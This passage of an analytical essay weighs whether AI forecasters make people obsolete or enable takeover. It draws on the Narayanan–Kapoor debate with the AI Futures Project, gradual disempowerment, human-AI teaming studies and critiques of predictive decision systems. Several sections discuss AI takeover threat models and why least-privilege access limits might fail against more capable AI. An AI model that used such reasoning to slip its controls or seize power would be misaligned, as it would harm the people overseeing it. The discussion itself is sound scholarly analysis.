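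People can hide their choices to some extent, though. *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* tested people at rock-paper-scissors against opponents they couldn't exploit. As a group, they responded to wins and losses roughly at random, and about half the players showed no detectable bias of this kind. The researchers looked for only a few kinds of pattern, so a machine might have found others. *Characterizing human random-sequence generation in competitive and non-competitive environments using Lempel–Ziv complexity* notes earlier findings that competition and feedback make people's choices more random. *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026) found a hint that facing a human opponent does too, but it tested only nine players.

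Habits that people share are of little use for prediction. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) used 61,335 strings of five rock-paper-scissors throws to predict the last throw from the first four. Giving each throw an equal chance produced an error of 0.8165, and looking up what had usually followed the same four throws reduced it only to 0.8120. Shannon's machine had the advantage of learning its opponent's own habits.

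When the options aren't equally good, randomising means sometimes taking the worse one. Suppose an army supplies a town by one of two roads, and one enemy raiding party waits on one of them. The main road can carry 100 tonnes a trip and the mountain road 50, but the raiders capture everything if they pick the right road. If the enemy can predict the army's choice, nothing arrives. If the army rolls a die before each trip and takes the main road only on a 1 or a 2, an average of 33 tonnes gets through wherever the raiders wait, which is a third of what the army could deliver in peacetime. No forecaster can push the average lower without finding out how the die fell, for example by watching the trucks leave.

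### How well a machine can predict one person

Games of this kind are unusual because the players try to be unpredictable. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested how well a language model could predict people who weren't trying to be unpredictable. An AI system interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The researchers then gave each transcript to the model and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would.

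The model predicted people's answers correctly 69% of the time. When the researchers asked the same people the same questions two weeks later, the people repeated their earlier answers 81% of the time. The researchers divided the first figure by the second, which gave the model a score of 85%. A model that knew only someone's age, sex, race and political leaning scored 71% on the same measure, so two hours of conversation added 14 points.

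A predictor could be right more than 81% of the time. Suppose someone answers yes-or-no questions with their usual opinion 90% of the time and gives the opposite answer the other 10%. They will give the same answer twice with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, but a predictor that always names their usual opinion will be right 90% of the time. If the ceiling is 90%, a score of 69% is further from the best possible than the 85% suggests. But if people are entirely sure about most questions and equally likely to say yes or no on the others, no predictor can beat their own consistency. The study doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, and newer models may well have improved on the 69%.

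It is also easier to predict someone's survey answer than to predict what would change it. Someone who wants to win over a general needs to predict how the general would respond to a threat, a bribe or an appeal to duty. The general has probably never faced that choice, so there are no past answers to copy.

### Noise as a defence

Inconsistency in human judgement supports the obsolescence argument but weakens the takeover argument. The less consistent people are, the worse their judgement and the harder they are to predict. If everyone took Kahneman's advice and made their decisions by a fixed routine, they would make fewer mistakes but be much easier to outmanoeuvre. The claim that people are too erratic to be trusted with decisions is therefore in tension with the claim that a machine could foresee what they will do.

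The conflict is smaller than it appears, because much of the variation a noise audit finds doesn't protect anyone from being predicted. A judge who is always severe on fraud adds to the variation among judges, but a lawyer who knows that judge can easily predict the sentence. Only variation from one occasion to the next makes a person harder to predict, and *Noise* describes it as the smaller part of most people's inconsistency. A machine with enough records of one person could learn the stable part.

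Noise also limits a predictor's power over individuals more than its power over crowds. If each of 10,000 voters independently has a 55% chance of supporting a candidate, nobody can predict any one vote with much confidence, but the candidate's share will fall within a percentage point of 55% about 95% of the time. Small influences add up in the same way. A message that raises a person's chance of saying yes from 50% to 52% is nearly useless for winning over a particular minister, but in an electorate of a million it adds 20,000 votes on average.

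None of this shows that a machine could find such messages, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to their essay, the AI Futures Project (the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario) asks whether someone who had seen only their native village could have predicted Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. This is a fair warning against assuming that the best persuader so far is the best possible, but it doesn't show how much better a machine could be.

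The same reply argues that there is no reason to treat the current human record in forecasting as the limit, because the best person in a city of a million will outdo the best person in a village of 100, and better tools have repeatedly raised the record. The AI Futures Project concedes, however, that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well and that forecasting may not have much room left for improvement. Its case for a takeover rests on AI that is better than people at nearly everything, which is a different and easier case to make than one based on prediction alone.

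### Intelligence and power

People today have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that human power comes from knowledge and technology more than from intelligence. People will have AI as part of that technology, so Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply to the essay, objects that this is true only by definition, since it credits every improvement in AI to the human who uses it. The post also argues that technology came from intelligence. It accepts that the world's most powerful people aren't the cleverest, but points out that they hire clever people. On this view, intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for power.

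The post's best example is chess. After losing to Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person and a computer playing together would beat the strongest computer alone. But by about 2013, the human partner no longer helped.

This is excellent evidence for the obsolescence argument, at least in chess, but much weaker evidence for the takeover argument. A person who only copies a good engine's moves is as hard to beat as the engine. Whether a takeover could succeed depends on whether the people under threat have a predictor about as good as their opponent's and whether it does what they ask. If both are true, Narayanan and Kapoor's point stands even if the people contribute nothing. If one small group has a predictor that nobody else can match, "people with AI" describes that group and not the people it threatens.

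Narayanan and Kapoor would also limit what AI systems can reach by applying the principle of least privilege from computer security, which gives each system only the access its task requires. The AI Futures Project thinks this would work against AI of roughly human ability but fail against more capable AI. It compares such precautions to a good password, which keeps out ordinary criminals but not Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. The comparison assumes an AI with a spy agency's skills and resources, which a record of accurate forecasts wouldn't give it. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is classified, which is a large omission when the question is who could seize power.

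### Experiments, factories and time

Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, while the program AlphaZero taught itself in hours to play chess better than any human. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the difference by the harm that mistakes can do on real roads. They expect the same problem wherever knowledge has to come from experiments on people, as with new drugs or economic policies, because they think societies won't and shouldn't let those experiments go much faster.

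The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. It therefore argues that progress has been slow because current AI learns inefficiently from data, and that this could improve. An efficient learner might not need many formal experiments on people, because it could learn about them from conversations. ChatGPT alone had a few hundred million conversations a day when the group wrote.

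Better prediction reduces the number of experiments needed but not the time each one takes, so both sides have a point. Suppose a company tests one drug at a time, each test takes a year, and one candidate in ten works. It will take ten years on average to find a drug that works. If a better predictor raises the success rate to one in two, the average falls to two years. A predictor that is always right would save only one more year, because the company would still have to run one test unless regulators were willing to skip it.

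Physical resources limit the gain in a similar way. Suppose supply trucks can take either of two roads. An enemy that could always predict which road they would take could stop them with one raiding party, but an enemy with two parties could block both roads without predicting anything. Perfect prediction gives the same advantage here as one extra raiding party, and it wouldn't help an enemy with no raiders. A predictor's owner could try to buy the missing resources, but factories and armies take years to build and are hard to hide. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that building robots and refitting factories would be slower than spreading software, though it doesn't regard the obstacle as insurmountable.

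### One predictor or many

A bettor who follows Kelly's formula gains only if their forecast is better than the market price, however accurate the forecast is. If two predictors both correctly give an event a 60% chance, and their owners hold all the money in the market, the price will be 60% and neither owner will gain anything. Roughly the same is true in politics and war, where knowing an opponent's next move is worth less if the opponent has learned from their own predictor that you know it.

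Near the end of 2026 there are many good predictors and no sign that one is far ahead of the rest. A hobbyist with a couple of thousand dollars won the Metaculus Cup, and the Kalshi developer had rivals with similar AIs within months. Seven months was long enough to make $2 million, but not to equip an army or build a chip factory. A lead is decisive only if it lasts until the owner has turned it into something rivals can't quickly copy.

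The AI Futures Project expects an AI company's lead to grow if the company uses its best system to do AI research, because the research produces better systems, which then do the research faster. The group expects this to produce extreme capabilities in a comparatively short time, during which the company could keep the results to itself. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI research to keep growing gradually, in which case rivals should usually have time to catch up. Which view is right matters more to the fourth premise than any result from a forecasting contest, because it determines whether one predictor will be far ahead or many will be close together.

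Competition among predictors doesn't protect people who don't have one. The professionals on Kalshi and Polymarket compete fiercely, and casual traders still lose money to them. Michael Boss, the trader who revises his bids 30 times a second, told the Journal that casual traders "have no chance". Such competition could stop any single owner from taking control and still leave most people with much less influence than they have now.

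## Why people might hand decisions to a predictor without being forced to

People could give their decisions to a machine rather than lose them in a takeover they resist. They might do so because the machine's advice works out well or because competitors who follow it are pulling ahead. The last premise of the obsolescence argument is that the more accurate party should decide, or will end up deciding. Competition and habit are relevant to whether that party will decide, but the claim that it should needs a separate defence.

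### An algorithm that knows you better than you do

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gives the best-known account of how people might come to defer to a predictor. In *Homo Deus* (2017), a talk about his book of the same name, he describes how people's source of authority has changed. In medieval Europe, people who wanted to know what to do asked God, through the Bible or a priest. Over the last few centuries, people came to treat their own feelings as the highest authority, so voters decide who should govern and customers decide whether a car is good.

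Relying on your own feelings to make decisions makes sense as long as nobody knows them better than you do. Harari thinks companies soon could. Amazon already tracks which pages of an e-book you read slowly and where you stopped reading. With a camera and a sensor on your body, it could learn which sentences made you laugh and which raised your blood pressure. If your feelings are the authority and Amazon can read them better than you can, it is sensible to ask Amazon what to read, and later what to study or whom to marry.

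The algorithm would only have to choose better than the average person, and people often regret their choice of degree or spouse ten years later. Harari uses Google Maps to show how trust grows. A driver ignores its directions at a junction, gets stuck in traffic and follows them next time. After a few years, the driver can't find the way without the app. In Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, he says that such people still have authority in theory but have lost it in practice.

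The navigation example works well because the app serves the driver's goal of a quick journey, and the driver soon finds out whether they or the app was right. Someone choosing between two partners can't try marriage to both, so they would have to trust the algorithm about marriage because it had been right about traffic. The algorithm would also have to learn what the person values, which is much harder than learning the state of the roads. And the company making the recommendation may have different goals from the user, as Amazon does when it recommends a book.

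Harari calls this a possibility, not a forecast. He is also describing what people may do, which doesn't show that they should do it. A doctor can usually predict the results of an operation better than the patient can, but that doesn't give the doctor the right to order one.

### What happens to people who overrule the machine

Harari's drivers defer because it suits them, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition could make people defer even if they would rather not. The paper is about AI in general, though a predictor alone is enough for the first part of its argument.

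Suppose a bank uses a system that predicts which borrowers will repay, and lets its loan officers overrule it. When the officers overrule it, they are right three times in ten. A rival bank that forbids overruling makes fewer bad loans, so it can charge less and attract customers. The first bank's managers look at the officers' record and tell them to stop overruling the system.

The bank then has little reason to train new officers, and few people will spend years learning a skill that nobody wants. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to begin before machines can do the whole job, because firms and workers will anticipate the change. The remaining officers get less practice at judging borrowers, which makes them worse at noticing the system's mistakes. Eventually, an officer who thinks the system has misjudged someone will have only a hunch to offer as evidence, and a poor track record. Directors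 and regulators may be no better able to challenge the system if they need another AI system to understand it.

Each step is plausible, but the process could be slow. If one bank earns 10% a year on its capital, another earns 8%, and both reinvest everything, the more profitable bank's share of their combined capital rises from 50% to only 59% in 20 years. Managers can copy a rival much faster than that, but they need to know that the machine caused the rival's success. Courts face even less pressure, because they don't lose defendants to more accurate courts. The loss of skill is also argued for rather than demonstrated, since Kulveit and colleagues didn't measure it and Harari's example of lost drivers is an anecdote.

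The paper goes on to argue that people might permanently lose their influence over the economy and the state without any machine trying to seize power. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can ignore them more easily. If AI did most of the work, every government could be in that position.

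Even if a predictor replaced all of a government's analysts, the government would still need nurses, builders and soldiers. But it could use forecasts of unrest to stop protests before they started, which would remove one of the ways citizens make themselves heard.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose control. That assumption matters for the larger claim but hardly affects the bank example, because the bank could replace its loan officers with systems that already exist. An interruption might leave the bank worse off if the system stopped working after everyone who could do the job had left.

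### Does it help to keep a person in the loop?

An obvious compromise is to have the machine advise and a person decide. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision.

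People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Researchers use standard deviations to pool tests with different scoring. When the people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse.

Two tasks from one study illustrate the difference. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When it was identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

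The hotel figures show how much that knowledge could improve accuracy. A review is either fake or real, so when the person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their mistakes are independent, the person alone is right in 0.55 × 0.27, or about 15%, of all cases, and the AI alone is right in 0.45 × 0.73, or about 33%. The person is therefore right in only 31% of the disagreements, much like the bank's loan officers. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score 88%. The combination scored 69%, which is what someone would get by overruling the AI in about a fifth of the disagreements, chosen at random. So although the people were sometimes right when the AI was wrong, they couldn't tell when.

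Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers now run a continually updated analysis of experiments with generative AI, in which AI agents find the papers and extract the results. The October 2026 release of *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but did worse by 0.35 than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. People with AI did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

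The most direct evidence on forecasting comes from *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), which used 30 technology ventures that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, so nobody could know the results. Language models read anonymous 500-word summaries of two ventures at a time and predicted which would raise more. They compared every pair twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers divided the same comparisons among themselves, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 ventures.

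The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The correlation was 0.45 for the best investor and 0.19 for the managers' combined ranking. When the researchers merged the best investor's ranking with the best model's, the correlation fell to 0.67. They warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a person with the last word reintroduces the errors the machine had avoided.

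The researchers merged the rankings afterwards, so the investor couldn't discuss the ventures with the model. With only 30 ventures, the gap between them could also be partly luck (p = 0.063). And an investor doesn't need to rank the failures correctly. The managers' five favourites raised 85% of what the actual top five raised, a result comparable to those of the best models, while the best investor's five raised only 50%. This measure is fragile too, because a single venture brought in about two-fifths of the top five's money. But it is a reason to be cautious about replacing the managers because their rankings correlated poorly with the actual ranking.

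Csaszar and colleagues propose that people choose the questions, gather the information and act on the forecasts, while the machine does the evaluation in between. This fits the finding about dividing the work. But it would do little to preserve people's skill at evaluation, and if the person acting on the forecasts only lowers accuracy, a firm that cares only about accuracy will eventually remove them.

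### Who was buying forecasts in 2026

By autumn 2026, forecasting companies had customers in finance, business and government. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy, because they can move fast when they see a chance to make money. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of its rival Mantic, says some customers already use Mantic's forecasts when trading. Mantic also supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for the regulation of its industry, and has worked for the British government.

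Nearly all of this comes from people with forecasts to sell. They also describe clients who buy advice, which is very different from letting the forecast decide. But if competition drives deference, it makes sense for hedge funds to go first, since they have many rivals and soon learn whether a forecast made money. Governments get slower feedback, but they have rivals too. Veselovsky is "a little bit scared" that Russia or China might have better systems, and a minister with the same fear might not wait for proof that the forecasts help.

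The people selling these systems are also working out how much human checking the systems need. Robert de Neufville, the forecaster who works with Preseen, writes in Telling the Future that this is now the main question about AI forecasters, rather than whether they are useful. He thinks the harder problem is using their forecasts, because decision-makers also need to know why an event is likely and what would make it less likely. Such explanations could help clients spot a bad forecast, but could also make one more convincing.

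### People who ignore good advice

There is plenty of evidence that people don't automatically defer to the more accurate predictor. Formulas were already matching or beating clinicians' judgements in the 1950s, yet hospitals still employ clinicians to make them. Kahneman would not have needed to advise replacing people with algorithms whenever possible if institutions did so unprompted.

In July 2026, Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centres were doing. FutureSearch's system estimated 1% and Preseen's 2.2%. Alexander's movement had just put its money and energy into getting such a treaty. He admits on Astral Codex Ten that the low estimates alarmed him, but he decided that the question was too unusual for the forecasters to be good at it. He also admits that this looks bad,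 because he had been complaining that other people wouldn't trust AI forecasters enough.

His reason isn't foolish, since subject experts have sometimes predicted the future of AI better than superforecasters. He could also have accepted the forecast and kept campaigning, as the Wright brothers could have accepted a 2% chance of success and carried on.

Alexander sees reasons why people might come to trust machines more than human experts. When a person says a candidate has an 11% chance, listeners complain that nobody could know that so precisely, but they expect such numbers from a computer. A machine may also seem less partisan. But he also sees technically minded people, some of whom are helping to build chatbots, post opinions every day without taking a moment to check them with a chatbot that would correct them.

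The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024 belong to a literature that finds two kinds of mistake. Some people follow a system's suggestions without looking further, and others ignore good suggestions because they dislike automation. The claim that the more accurate party will end up deciding is therefore most believable in places like hedge funds, where mistakes quickly cost money. In a court or a marriage, a predictor's influence could lag behind its accuracy for a very long time.

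### When accuracy isn't enough

Whether people should defer to a predictor is a separate question from whether they would. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then decide how to treat the person on that basis, such as those that help decide who gets bail, a job or a loan. The researchers collected 47 possible cases from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight closely. They list seven recurring flaws and conclude that any such system is illegitimate by default unless its developer can show how it avoids them.

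Some of the flaws are inaccuracies. The health technology company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company claimed that a patient who would develop sepsis got a higher score than one who wouldn't at least 76% of the time. Researchers later measured 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Some American courts used a bail tool built on data in which violent reoffending was more than ten times as common as it was where they used the tool, so it recommended locking up too many people. These are good reasons to test a system where it will be used. But they don't refute the claim that the more accurate party should decide, because in these cases the machine was less accurate than its users thought.

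Other flaws would remain even if the predictions were perfect. The company Optum wanted to find patients who needed extra care, but its system predicted their healthcare costs. People who have trouble getting treatment cost less, so a flawless forecast of costs would still overlook some of the sickest. A proposal for allocating donated kidneys would have relied on predictions of how long each patient would live after a transplant. That would have given people with kidney disease a reason to neglect their kidneys, because someone whose kidneys fail at a younger age has more years to gain. Testing the predictions' accuracy wouldn't reveal either problem. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) recommends asking what happens when an institution starts using such a system.

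### Someone to answer for mistakes

In 2013 the Netherlands began using an algorithm to detect welfare fraud. According to Wang and colleagues, it wrongly accused 30,000 parents, and some ended up with debts of hundreds of thousands of euros. Many of the accusations were based on incorrect data, but the parents had no way to challenge them. The prime minister and the whole cabinet eventually resigned.

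A more accurate system would have accused fewer innocent parents, but it wouldn't have helped those it still wrongly accused. If a system wrongly accuses only 1% of a million innocent families, 10,000 families still need someone who will listen and can correct the mistake. Wang and colleagues argue that a proper system of appeals uses up the savings that made automation attractive. That may be true when the savings are small, but when a forecast costs a few dollars and a human investigation costs thousands, there should be money left for appeals.

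A decision that nobody can explain is also harder to appeal. Harari gives the example of a bank whose staff can't say why its algorithm refused a loan. They use the algorithm because it finds patterns they can't see. Csaszar and colleagues think a language model's decisions are easier to explain than a manager's gut feeling, because the model can write out its reasoning before it chooses. The written reasons may not be what produced the answer, but the same is true of the reasons people give.

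This suggests a different job for the person in the loop. A welfare office could let a machine choose which files to investigate for fraud but still require an official to prove it. The official would hear the family's side and take responsibility for the decision, even if this made decisions no more accurate. This would work only if officials sometimes overruled the machine. If they lost the skill or confidence to disagree, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the machine would in effect be deciding the case.

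### Being judged on what other people did

An early draft of *Against Predictive Optimization* describes a hypothetical American state that drops its minimum driving age. Anyone can apply for a licence, but they only get one if a model predicts that they are unlikely to have an accident in the next year. The state expects to cut accidents among teenage drivers by 15% while giving licences to 10% more teenagers. The model turns out to rely heavily on wealth and neighbourhood, so some families move house to improve their children's scores. Teenagers who fail can't find out what they did wrong.

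People who are refused a driving licence because of a prediction may have done nothing wrong. Suppose the state refuses everyone whose predicted chance of an accident in the next year is above 10%, and the model is perfectly calibrated. About nine in ten of the applicants just over that threshold would have driven all year without an accident. The state refuses them because other people who resembled them had accidents.

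A minimum driving age also keeps careful 15-year-olds off the road because of the careless ones. But it treats everyone of the same age alike, and everyone knows when it will stop applying to them. The complaint is therefore about which facts an institution may hold against someone. It is strongest for punishment, where most people think only a person's own acts should count. It is much weaker when the prediction is used to help someone, since few patients would object if a doctor gave them an extra check-up because people like them often fall ill.

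### Choosing for oneself

Harari told Nautilus that people have long understood life as a drama of decision-making. He wondered what would be left of Hamlet if the prince asked Siri what to do. On this view, people would lose something by handing over their choices, even if every choice turned out better.

Alexander's proposal would avoid part of that loss. If someone asked his ideal AI system whether to marry their partner, it might read the couple's messages and put the chance of divorce within five years at 85%, but it wouldn't say yes or no. Asked about an election, it would describe what each candidate's presidency might be like. People would still make the choice, though whoever chose to forecast divorce rather than happiness or children would have some influence over it.

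The value of choosing for oneself is a reason for people to keep making decisions about their own lives, even if a predictor would make them better. That reason doesn't apply to loan officers, judges or surgeons at work, because their mistakes harm other people. A surgeon can't expect patients to accept a higher risk of death because the surgeon enjoys using their own judgement.

### The harm in refusing

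Wang and colleagues concede that human judgement is noisy, costly, biased and often arbitrary. Anyone who rejects a better predictor chooses to keep those faults, which harm people. *Compounding Injustice* (2020) cites a 2017 paper, *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, which argued that basic regression methods could greatly improve judges' bail decisions. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a two-variable formula predicted reoffending correctly in 67% of cases, compared with 63% for the people they tested. If judges do no better than those people, refusing the formula means about 400 extra mistakes for every 10,000 defendants, including jailing harmless people and releasing people who go on to commit crimes.

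Harari worries more than most about giving authority to algorithms, but he wants them to drive cars. He told Nautilus that traffic accidents kill more than a million people a year, nearly always because of bad human decisions, and that letting computers drive might prevent 90% of them.

These harms make it hard to accept a rule that only a machine's decisions need to be justified. Someone sent to prison by a severe judge could fairly ask why nobody made the judge prove that the sentence was better than the alternative. It would be more consistent to apply the same tests to people and machines: how often they are wrong, whether they are aiming at the right outcome, and what a person can do about a mistake. Human decision-makers would fail some of these tests, and so would many of the systems that Wang and colleagues studied.

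A prediction method can sometimes be both accurate and open. Wang and colleagues note that, for a range of tasks, a well-designed formula that someone can work out by hand is about as accurate as machine learning. A court could publish such a formula, and defendants could check the arithmetic and dispute the facts it uses. That won't work for a forecast that a language model assembles from 200 sources, where the accuracy may depend on details that no short formula could include.
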